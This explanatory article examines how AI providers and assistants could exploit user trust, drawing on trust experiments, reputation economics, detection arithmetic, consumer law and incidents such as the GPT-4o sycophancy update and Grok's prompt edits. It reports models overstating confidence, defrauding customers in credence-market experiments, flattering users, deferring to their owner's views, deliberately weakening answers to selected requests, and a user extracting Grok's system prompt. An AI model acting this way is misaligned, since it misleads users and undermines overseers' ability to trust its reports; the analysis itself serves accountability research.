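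Over the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record as helpful, unhelpful or mixed. The helpful assistant always argued for the correct answer, the unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and the mixed one did each half the time. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its view. In some conditions, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

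| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Final question | Adopted the AI's answer: helpful / mixed / unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% / 80% / 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | One they were unsure about | 90% / 88% / 89% |
| 3 | 420 students, about half of whom talked to the AI | Yes | One they had right and were sure about | 67% / not tested / 21% |
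| 3 | Same experiment | No | One they had right and were sure about | 38% / not tested / 48% |
| 4 | 386 adults recruited online, some as advisers | Yes | One they were sure about, right or wrong | 90% / 55% / not tested |

When participants received feedback, an assistant's record strongly affected whether they believed it. Without feedback, they were as ready to believe an assistant that had been wrong all four times as one that had been right every time. In the third experiment, the figure for the unhelpful assistant (48%) was higher than for the helpful one (38%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

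The helpful assistant in the third experiment most closely resembles a trusted service that changes. After four correct answers, it argued for a false one on a question that participants had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. It persuaded 67% of those who had received feedback, compared with 38% of those who had not. Feedback protected people from an assistant that had been wrong from the start, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one that gave a wrong answer after several correct ones. Jones and colleagues did not plan to test this comparison, but with roughly 50 people in each group, a 29-percentage-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

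Participants were even easier to mislead when they were unsure. In the first experiment, the previously helpful assistant succeeded in 96% of the conversations in which it argued for a false final answer, but there were only 24 of these. The experiments stopped after the fifth conversation, so they don't show how quickly people would have recovered once feedback exposed the false answer. The mixed assistant's results give some idea. In the first experiment, the share of people it persuaded when it disagreed with them fell from 77% to 54% across the first four conversations.

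In the first experiment, many participants still relied on the unhelpful assistant when they had no firm view of their own, even though they had stopped trusting it much. It persuaded 61% of participants after feedback had confirmed four errors, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

People who received no feedback could still detect some errors. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, assistants that disagreed with participants persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 48% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. Participants resisted many false claims but were no warier of the assistant by the final question. They may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The same explanation fits the colour experiment, where participants used a worsening aid less but did not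 report trusting it less.

The fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers. When an adviser disagreed with a participant in their first conversation, the AI succeeded 83% of the time and the human 50%. The AI's rate was already high, so a good record could raise it only a little, to 90%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust in language models and lose it, rather than building it over time. A comparison that better matched the share of true claims gave a larger rise, from 74% to 90%, but the strength of this result depended on the baseline used.

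This weakens the assumption that users must spend months with an assistant before anyone can exploit their trust. Experience may still matter, because most participants had probably used a chatbot before, and 94% of those advised by GPT-5 correctly judged that they were talking to an AI. Some of their apparent initial trust may have come from using other assistants.

Even when participants knew that an assistant was often wrong, they could not tell why. In the first experiment, the researchers had instructed the unhelpful assistant to mislead, but participants rated its errors as about equally likely to be honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) or the result of such instructions (5.9). Users of a commercial assistant face the same difficulty when they discover errors.

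These percentages may not hold in everyday use. The first three experiments recruited students at a single American university, and only students were tested without feedback. Participants weren't paid for correct answers, and they had all five conversations in one session, which averaged little more than a minute each in the first experiment. The researchers also told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. An assistant with a bug would rarely defend its mistakes so skilfully, so the results are better evidence about deliberate steering than about accidental loss of quality.

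### When trust outlasts reliability

Trust can last indefinitely if users don't see the errors. In the Beta model with equal weights, a user who notices only one in five of the failures of an 80% reliable assistant perceives a 96% success rate, so their trust settles at 0.96 however long they keep using it.

Users can also miss an error because the result is good enough. Yang and colleagues had 75 people pick out pictures they had seen before, with recommendations from an automated aid. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong, which suggests that people judge advice partly by the outcome. If an assistant picks a slower train to earn a commission but the user still arrives on time, his trust stays the same.

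When users have to wait to learn how an assistant's advice turned out, their trust stays high in the meantime. If someone asks for ten pieces of financial advice a week and finds out six months later how each one worked, they will receive about 260 answers from a changed assistant before learning the result of the first. Even then, they may not know whether to blame the advice. Jones and colleagues give the example of job applications, which can fail for many reasons.

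Users also keep trusting advice that they lack the knowledge to judge. When participants received no feedback, Jones and colleagues' assistants changed 89% of their minds about questions they were unsure of in the second experiment, and 44% about questions they had confidently answered correctly in the third. Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were not.

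When participants in Fan and colleagues' study judged an answer by its explanation, they trusted correct and wrong answers almost equally, at 4.59 and 4.53 out of 7. When they relied on their own knowledge, they rated correct answers 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47, but they relied on it for only about a fifth of the wrong answers. The researchers had removed the least convincing explanations beforehand, so ordinary mistakes would probably be easier to spot. Participants trusted correct answers much more than wrong ones on easy questions, but trusted wrong answers slightly more on hard questions. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology, medicine and health, where wrong answers averaged 5.10 and correct ones 4.76. Medical advice is often a credence good, meaning that patients cannot judge its quality even after following it, so they may never get the feedback that would correct such a mistake.

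## When a provider gains by spending its reputation, and what deters it

When trust falls more slowly than reliability, a provider could give users less for a while and still keep their business. Whether it gains by doing so depends on how likely users are to find out and what it loses if they do. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s, mostly in relation to human advisers.

### An enemy that tells the truth

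*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person (the receiver) who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser knows something the receiver needs to know. An adviser who is a friend wants the receiver to choose well, and one who is an enemy wants the opposite. Both would claim to be friends, so the receiver can only judge by the adviser's record.

In each round, the adviser learns the facts and makes a report to the receiver, who acts on it and then finds out whether it was true. An adviser who is a friend tells the truth. An enemy can gain immediately by lying, but this exposes it as an enemy, and the receiver ignores it from then on. It can instead tell the truth, which helps the receiver now but keeps the enemy credible for a later round in which a lie would be worth more. At some point the enemy does better by lying, or "cashing in".

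A two-round version shows where that point lies. The truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The receiver picks a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the truth. An enemy adviser gains the receiver's loss multiplied by that round's stakes. Suppose the receiver is 90% sure that the adviser is a friend.

In the last round, the enemy has no further use for its reputation, so it lies. If it reports 1 when the truth is 0, a receiver who is 90% sure the sender is not an enemy picks 0.9 and loses 0.81. Had the enemy already been exposed, the receiver would have picked 0.5 and lost only 0.25. An intact reputation is therefore worth 0.56 times the last round's stakes to the enemy. Lying in the first round, to a receiver who expects the truth, gains it that round's full stakes. So the enemy is certain to tell the truth if the first-round stakes are less than 56% of the last-round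 stakes. Above about 94% it is certain to lie, and in between it lies some of the time. If the receiver is only 60% sure, the 56% threshold drops to 11%, because a weak reputation is worth little in the last round.

If a hostile adviser would also tell the truth when the stakes are low, the user learns nothing about an adviser's motives from accurate low-stakes advice. A hundred correct train times show that an assistant is competent with timetables, but they are poor evidence of how it would advise on a mortgage, where the provider might have much more to gain.

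*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a five-round example that follows a model by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. In each round, a board hires either a safe candidate worth 0.5 or an able one worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the able candidate shares its aims. It would choose the safe candidate for a single round, but over five rounds it starts with the able one. Even if he doesn't share its aims, he follows its policy for three rounds, has an even chance of following it in the fourth, and follows his own in the fifth. The board's estimate stays at one in three for the first three rounds, because he would follow its policy then whatever his aims. It rises to one in two only if he also follows the policy in the fourth round, when a candidate with different aims might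 not.

The board can still expect about 4.2 over the five rounds, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. Users may likewise be better off with a provider that will eventually exploit them than with no assistant, provided the good period is long and the final loss is limited.

The enemy in Sobel's model behaves well because a single lie ends its influence. But real users are more forgiving. Many participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments kept following an assistant after seeing it proved wrong several times. An enemy advising such users would lose less by lying, so it would have reason to exploit their trust earlier.

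Concern for reputation can also distort honest advice. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), a good adviser who doesn't want to look biased may hold back a true recommendation because a biased adviser would make the same one. If advisers care enough about looking unbiased, their advice carries no information. An honest assistant could similarly decide not to name an advertiser's product, even when it is the best choice, to avoid seeming paid to recommend it.

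### How long a reputation can last

In Sobel's model, the receiver learns for certain whether each report was true and takes a false one as proof of bad intent. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) instead assumes that the adviser's own information is sometimes wrong. A false report may then be an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate people repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". This model fits AI assistants better because they all make mistakes.

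In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved that such a reputation can't last for ever. In their model, a long-lived firm deals with a series of customers who each buy once. Customers believe the firm may be one that always delivers high quality. Otherwise it is an ordinary firm that maximises its profit and would gain on any single sale by cutting quality. Customers see only results, which tend to be better when quality is high but may turn out well or badly either way. If the firm is ordinary, customers eventually learn this with probability one in every Nash equilibrium (where nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy).

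Suppose customers were sure that even an ordinary firm would deliver high quality this month. They would put any bad result down to luck, so the firm's reputation would not suffer and it would have no reason to pay for high quality. An ordinary firm must therefore cut quality at least some of the time, and customers gradually learn from the results what kind of firm it is.

A firm with a strong reputation loses very little trust each time it cuts quality. Suppose users are 99.9% sure that a provider is committed to an assistant that gets 90% of answers right, and the only other possibility they consider is that its assistant gets 80% right. One wrong answer lowers their confidence only to 99.8%.

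The theorem does not determine how long the reputation lasts. A user who starts out 99.9% sure that the assistant is right 90% of the time, rather than 80%, and who learns whether each answer was right, needs about 155 answers to fall to 50% confidence if the true rate is 80%. If the provider has cut accuracy only to 89% and the user is comparing 90% with 89%, the same drop takes about 12,800 answers, or nearly 25 years at ten questions a week.

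The result also rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI assistants:

- Any result can occur whatever the firm does, so no single result proves that it cut quality. This is realistic for an assistant that makes mistakes.
- With enough results, customers could work out what the firm is doing. This fails when users never learn whether advice was good, and then nothing in the theorem forces the truth out.
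- The firm is either committed or ordinary from the start and never changes. A provider can change its managers, its owners or its model.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a firm's reputation can last if customers keep having new reasons to wonder what kind of firm it is. Because these customers never become certain enough to dismiss a bad result, the firm continues to have a reason to avoid one. By this reasoning, a provider has more reason to be honest if its users remember that it can change its assistant overnight than if they have made up their minds about it.

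*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. Before each task the agent reports how confident it is, and the user sees how it performs only if they hand the task over. Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium, because a user who believed the agent was honest would excuse a failure as bad luck, so the agent could safely exaggerate.

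The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told it the true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this destroyed 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss came from information missing from the reports, which even a sophisticated user could not have recovered. The experiment shows how a model may act when its payoff depends on being used, but not whether any commercial assistant has such an objective.

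### Advice that users can't judge afterwards

Most shoppers can judge a chair before they buy it and a restaurant meal after they have eaten it. With a credence good, such as medical treatment or a car repair, they can't judge the quality even afterwards, usually because the seller also decides what they need. Users can judge the quality of some of an AI assistant's work, but the rest is a credence good.

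| Use of an assistant | What the user can find out | Credence good? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an email | Whether it reads well, before sending it | No |
| Finding a train | Whether the train runs, but often not whether a better one existed | Partly |
| Writing code | Whether it runs, but often not whether it has a hidden security flaw | Partly |
| Choosing a pension or insurance policy | How it turned out, years later and mixed with luck | Mostly |
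| Advice on symptoms or a legal dispute | What happened, but not what other advice would have led to | Mostly |
| Paying by the amount of text processed | The provider's own count | Yes |

The last row concerns developers and companies that pay by the token, a word or fragment of a word. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens and a dishonest provider could bill as four, though the customer receives the same word. Even if the provider had to disclose the probabilities behind each token, the researchers' algorithm could find longer splits that looked plausible, and it cost less to run than the extra charges brought in. The researchers do not accuse any company of overcharging this way.

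*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested credence markets with people and language models as the experts. Each customer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. An expensive treatment solved both kinds, and a cheap one solved only the small kind. Experts could cheat by giving too little treatment, giving too much, or charging for treatment they had not given. An assistant's provider could do the same by using too little computation on a hard question, running a long and expensive job for an easy one, or charging for computation it had not used.

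In experimental markets between people, making experts liable for solving the customer's problem improved efficiency, but letting customers verify which treatment they had received did not. This is a reason to doubt that a label naming the model is enough to deter AI providers from exploiting trust. A user who sees that a small model answered still doesn't know whether the question needed a large one. When language models played the experts, they consistently tried to defraud customers unless their instructions included concern for others. But each market lasted a single round, so the experts had no reputation to protect.

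Reputation can still deter bad advice when customers see only the advice. Suppose an assistant recommends an expensive policy to 30% of its users. That percentage is the same whether or not those are the users who need it. Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, show that a patient adviser can build a reputation for recommending the policy to the right people if it would rather sell to them than to any other group of the same size. When it earns the same from every sale, even a slight reason not to lie can be enough. If it earns most from the customers the policy suits least, it prefers the wrong 30%, and its reputation doesn't protect customers. The model also assumes that customers can see all past advice, whereas chat users normally see only their own.

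### How likely detection must be

A simple calculation shows how much risk of discovery it takes to deter a provider. Suppose it earns $10 a month from each user by serving them honestly (*m*) and could earn an extra $3 by degrading the service (*g*). It discounts future money by 1% a month (*r*), and 5% of users leave each month for ordinary reasons (*c*). A user who detects the degradation leaves for good, and *d* is the monthly chance of that. Leaving aside small differences in timing, an honestly served user is worth

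**m / (r + c) = 10 / 0.06 = $167**

and a user of the degraded service is worth

**(m + g) / (r + c + d)**

Degrading pays when the second amount is larger, which happens if

**d < g(r + c) / m = 3 × 0.06 / 10 = 1.8%**

The provider gains $3 a month and risks losing $167, so it breaks even when a user's chance of noticing is 3/167, or 1.8%, a month. That adds up to about 20% over a year. But users stay for only 20 months on average, so at this threshold about three in four would leave for other reasons before noticing anything. The provider is therefore deterred only if more than about a quarter of its users would eventually find out.

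| Change to the example | Monthly chance of detection below which degrading pays |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Ordinary departures rise from 5% to 10% a month | 3.3% |
| Honest margin falls from $10 to $5 | 3.6% |
| Detection also costs the provider a penalty of $100 per user | 1.1% |
| Only 30% of users who notice leave | 6.0% |
| Only 30% of users who notice leave, and ordinary departures fall to 2% | 3.0% |

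Easier switching can weaken or strengthen deterrence. If users move between assistants more often for ordinary reasons, each user is worth less to the provider, which then has less to lose by cheating them. But people who use several assistants can compare answers and may notice a decline sooner. In the example, doubling ordinary departures to 10% raises the threshold from 1.8% to 3.3%, so easier switching strengthens deterrence only if it raises the chance of detection by more than it raises the threshold.

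Penalties always lower the threshold. With a penalty of *F* dollars per user, the provider risks $167 plus *F*, and the threshold becomes 3 / (167 + *F*). Doubling the penalty from $100 to $200 lowers the threshold from 1.1% to 0.8%.

A provider may gain more from a small cut in accuracy than from a large one. Suppose a ten-point cut earns $3 a month and users have a 5% monthly chance of noticing it. The cut doesn't pay, because that chance is well above the break-even level of 1.8%. A one-point cut might earn $0.30 a month, which lowers the break-even level to 0.18%. In the earlier calculation, a one-point cut took about 80 times as many answers to detect as a ten-point cut. If the chance of noticing drops in proportion, it is about 0.06% a month, and the small cut pays.

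An outside tester can deter the provider even if no ordinary user would ever notice the change, because users may leave once the tester exposes it. A 2% monthly chance of exposure is enough if every user would then leave. If only a fifth would leave, the monthly chance has to be above 9%.

This calculation applies to deliberate choices, not bugs. When a provider cuts costs, *g* is what it saves on computing, and when it changes the assistant's objective, *g* might be commission or extra sales. The dollar figures are invented, and providers don't publish the real ones. The chance of detection is the hardest number to estimate, and it is probably much lower for biased advice than for an assistant that forgets what it was doing.

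### Memory and attachment

Lock-in means that users lose something by leaving, even for a better assistant. They may lose months of saved preferences and past conversations. Many people who notice a decline may therefore stay, which weakens the threat of departure. But lock-in also keeps satisfied users from drifting away, which makes each one more valuable to an honest provider. In the example, cutting ordinary departures to 2% halves the threshold to 0.9%. If only 30% of those who notice then leave, the threshold rises to 3.0%. With these figures, lock-in makes degrading more attractive overall if fewer than half of the users who notice leave.

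People who use AI as a companion give the clearest accounts of lock-in. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users. They argue that companion platforms sell continuity, because users must keep paying to keep the relationship. Participants who recognised risks usually kept using the service and tried to manage the harm themselves. If this behaviour is common, detection does not end the relationship, contrary to the assumption in the basic calculation.

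Eom and colleagues also distinguish companies that sell companionship from companies whose general assistants some people use for companionship. A companion company has a commercial reason to keep its characters consistent. A general provider may change or withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to companionship, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o. Some users who were attached to the model grieved. They had lost something they relied on, but that is not evidence that OpenAI meant to exploit them.

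*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as relevant to teenagers. It describes how memory limits, subscriptions and changes to the model can turn emotional attachment to an AI companion into technical and economic dependence. People could feel guilt or grief about the companion even when they knew it was artificial. The paper recommends letting users control the companion's memory and take their data elsewhere.

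Both studies drew on online communities where people discuss these relationships, so they probably over-represent strong attachment. Neither measured how many people leave after a change for the worse, which is necessary for the calculation. Portable memory should raise that number by reducing the practical difficulty of leaving, but it may do little for someone who is attached to the way a particular model talks.

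### Competition and staff

A provider that exploits its users' trust will lose them to a rival only if they can tell that the rival is better. Users can notice when code fails to run, but judging pension advice is much harder. Price competition can weaken deterrence, because a provider that earns $5 a month from each user it serves honestly has half as much to lose as one that earns $10.

Erlei's experiment suggests how competition could work for credence goods. Some experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. The two most popular objectives were maximising the expert's own earnings and maximising the total gain for both sides. When customers could see the choice, experts who chose objectives that included others' interests strongly outcompeted both those who chose selfish objectives and those who made their own decisions. The gain in efficiency disappeared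 when the choice was hidden. Customers could rely on the disclosure because the experimenter guaranteed it, but a provider's statement about its own assistant has no such guarantee. Erlei notes that regulation may be needed to make such statements more than "cheap talk".

Employees can expose changes that users can't see. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden change has an independent one in 2,000 chance of making it public in any month. If 37 people know, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given month is just over 1.8%. A secret commission scheme would probably involve at least that many people, since somebody has to sign contracts, send invoices and write the instructions. A few people could make a small edit to a system prompt, so exposure would be less likely. If training gradually pushes an assistant toward keeping people online, staff may see usage rise without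 knowing why, and so have nothing to disclose.

Internal messages can also show why a provider changed its assistant, which outside tests of the assistant's answers can't do. Legal protection for whistleblowers depends on what they report. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which don't include biased shopping advice. The state's general whistleblower law covers employees who report suspected breaches of the law to the authorities, but it may not protect someone who reports a harmful but legal change.

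### What the law would require someone to prove

The US Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems.

| Legal ground | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Deception, under the FTC Act | A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, about something that matters to their choices |
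| Unfairness, under the FTC Act | A practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh |
| Harmful manipulation, under the EU AI Act | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to one they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm |

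The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone, but it does have to show that something was misleading, which is much easier when the company has made a specific promise. If a provider advertises one model and secretly serves a cheaper one, its claim is false. OpenAI's promise that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers would also be false if payment influenced them. If a provider has promised nothing about reasoning effort and quietly lowers it, the FTC would have a harder case, because it would have to argue that staying silent was itself misleading or that the change was unfair. An accidental decline in performance could also breach the ban if the company learned of it and kept advertising the old performance.

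The direct penalty is often small. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2021 the Supreme Court closed the agency's main route for recovering consumers' money directly through the courts. The FTC can obtain an order to stop, then seek fines if the company disobeys. A first case therefore deters mostly through publicity and the loss of users.

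The FTC can also demand internal documents. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency had reportedly asked for records about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported later that month that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent demands to people at other AI companies. An investigator would need documents and testimony of this kind to tell a bug from a deliberate decision. However, the inquiry is reportedly about safety and privacy, so it is not evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI secretly lowered quality or changed whom its assistant serves.

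The EU ban is harder to apply to the cases considered here. Lower reasoning effort makes an assistant worse without manipulating anyone. Hidden steering comes closer, and the ban covers techniques that have a distorting effect even if nobody intended it. Steering a user onto a slower train for a commission would still fall outside the ban, because arriving half an hour late is not significant harm. Steering someone's retirement savings into a bad fund might be covered, if an investigator could show that the assistant's technique caused the choice. Eom and colleagues add that the Act was written mainly with task-based systems in mind, while harm from companions can build up over weeks or months without any single decision to point to.

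The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large provider that takes in $20 a month per user, 7% is about $17 per user. Adding that to the $167 already at risk in the example lowers the threshold only from 1.8% to 1.6%, and this assumes that everyone who detects the change can prove it to a regulator.

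## How an assistant's objective can shift without users seeing it

Even if no advertiser is paying, a provider can change an assistant's objective by rewarding different answers in training, editing its standing instructions, or weakening its answers to requests the provider would rather not help with.

### Training on user approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that shifted the assistant's objective by mistake. The assistant became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of their interests. OpenAI later explained in unusual detail how this had happened. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

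The problem arose in the last stage of training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. It then has the model write answers to many prompts, scores them with several reward signals (for accuracy, safety and user approval, among others), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals and their weights determine what the model is in effect trained to achieve. OpenAI's staff choose both, and users can't see those choices.

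For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and added more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Some invented numbers show how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher total:

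**total = main score + w × approval score**

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as *w*, the weight on approval, is below 0.4. Suppose the company tests two changes separately, and each raises *w* from 0 to 0.3. The honest answer stays ahead in both tests, by 0.92 to 0.87. With both changes in place, *w* is 0.6 and the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.14 to 1.04.

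OpenAI tested the update before release, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to release the update.

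The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, then used their approval to judge the training. A model that had learned to flatter users would do better on the test than one that hadn't.

OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

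OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even small changes in future and to test for sycophancy before release. The flattery was strong enough that people complained within days. A milder shift could have lasted much longer, because tests that missed a large change would probably have missed a small one too.

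### How flattery can raise trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people in controlled experiments also preferred a flattering model (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026, first released in 2025). They began by comparing 11 language models with people, and found that the models affirmed what a user had done 49% more often on average. In 2,000 Reddit posts where the site's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

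The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read one reply, which either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite.

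The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was among people who got the flattering version.

| What participants rated | First experiment (imagined dispute) | Third experiment (own conflict, live chat) |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
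| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The flattering model gave people worse help with their conflicts, and they trusted it more. The increase was small, less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 7 in the live chats. But it was in the wrong direction, because users would need their trust to fall to protect themselves.

Lower trust might not protect users from an assistant's flattery. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected their judgement about as much as the supposed person's did. Many participants also described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly influenced.

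The study's main weakness is that no participant talked to a neutral model. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The difference in trust may therefore come partly from dislike of a model that condemned whatever the participant had done. In the live chats, some participants had presumably behaved reasonably and were right to distrust a model instructed to disagree. The study also covered a single session and asked people whether they would return, without recording whether they did. No participant saw an assistant they already relied on become more flattering.

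If the preference carries over to real use, the risk of losing users becomes a much weaker deterrent. In the earlier example, a user who was served honestly and brought in $10 a month was worth $167. If flattery cut ordinary departures from 5% to 4.5% a month, the same user would be worth $182 without the provider selling anything extra.

A simulation by researchers at Google DeepMind includes a related effect, which they call a trust trap. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, assume that people use an assistant more when its picture of their values matches the values they hold:

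**chance of use = exp(−γ × d²)**

Here *d* is the distance between the two, and *γ* sets how much a mismatch discourages people from using the assistant. A similar formula measures how well someone's values suit their surroundings. If both constants are 1 and *d* is 0.1, the user turns to the assistant 99% of the time. If the user and the assistant both drift 1.5 units away from what their surroundings require but are still 0.1 apart, that figure stays the same, while the benefit to the user falls to about 0.1 out of 1. The trap follows from the assumption that agreement alone drives use, so the simulation is not evidence that people behave this way. Cheng and colleagues' results make the assumption more plausible for advice about personal conflicts.

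### Edits to the standing instructions

Training a new version of an assistant takes time and many people, but one employee can rewrite its system prompt in minutes. Several changes in 2025 to the instructions of Grok, xAI's assistant on the social network X, show how such changes become known.

In February, an xAI employee added an instruction for Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI, so the instruction protected the owner's reputation rather than serving users who wanted a straight answer. A user found it by telling Grok to print the instructions it followed when asked who spread the most disinformation on X, eWeek reported.

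According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as proof that the system worked, because xAI had left the prompt open for users to read.

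Removing the line did not fully restore the old answers. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected further training or some other control on Grok's output, but an ordinary model update might also explain the change. Either way, a published prompt shows users only one of the things that shape an answer.

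The edit in May was much easier to spot. On 14 May, Grok began to answer unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. It did this even when people asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's performance. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the behaviour first, and other outlets confirmed it. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to tighten its reviews, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

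Outsiders caught the May edit because it affected conversations that had nothing to do with South Africa. If it had changed only the answers to questions about South Africa, most users would never have seen it, and many of those who did would not have known enough to object.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI said that a code update on the night of 7 July had accidentally reactivated old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, and identified three lines as responsible in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). One told Grok to answer posts as a human would and "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to put engaging users ahead of its core values and to reinforce leanings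 users already showed, including hate speech.

Instructing Grok to be engaging produced much the same fault as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal, because both encouraged the model to please the user. The instruction sounds harmless, and whoever wrote it presumably meant to make Grok more enjoyable to talk to.

xAI also made a political change on purpose that month. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Musk had announced days earlier that Grok had improved "significantly" and that users would notice a difference, as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) recounts. Readers could see the wording and still disagree about whom it served. Someone who already distrusts the press may think it makes Grok more accurate, while someone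 who doesn't may think it makes Grok serve its owner's politics.

A model may also lean toward its provider without being instructed to. Later in July, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject to align itself with the company. According to the statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the model's reasoning was that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own but was made by xAI. xAI adjusted the prompts to stop this.

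### Weaker answers to selected requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a restriction designed to be invisible to the users it affected. When the company's filters detected a request for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, the model gave a worse answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about safety testing, but that users would get no notice in the conversation.

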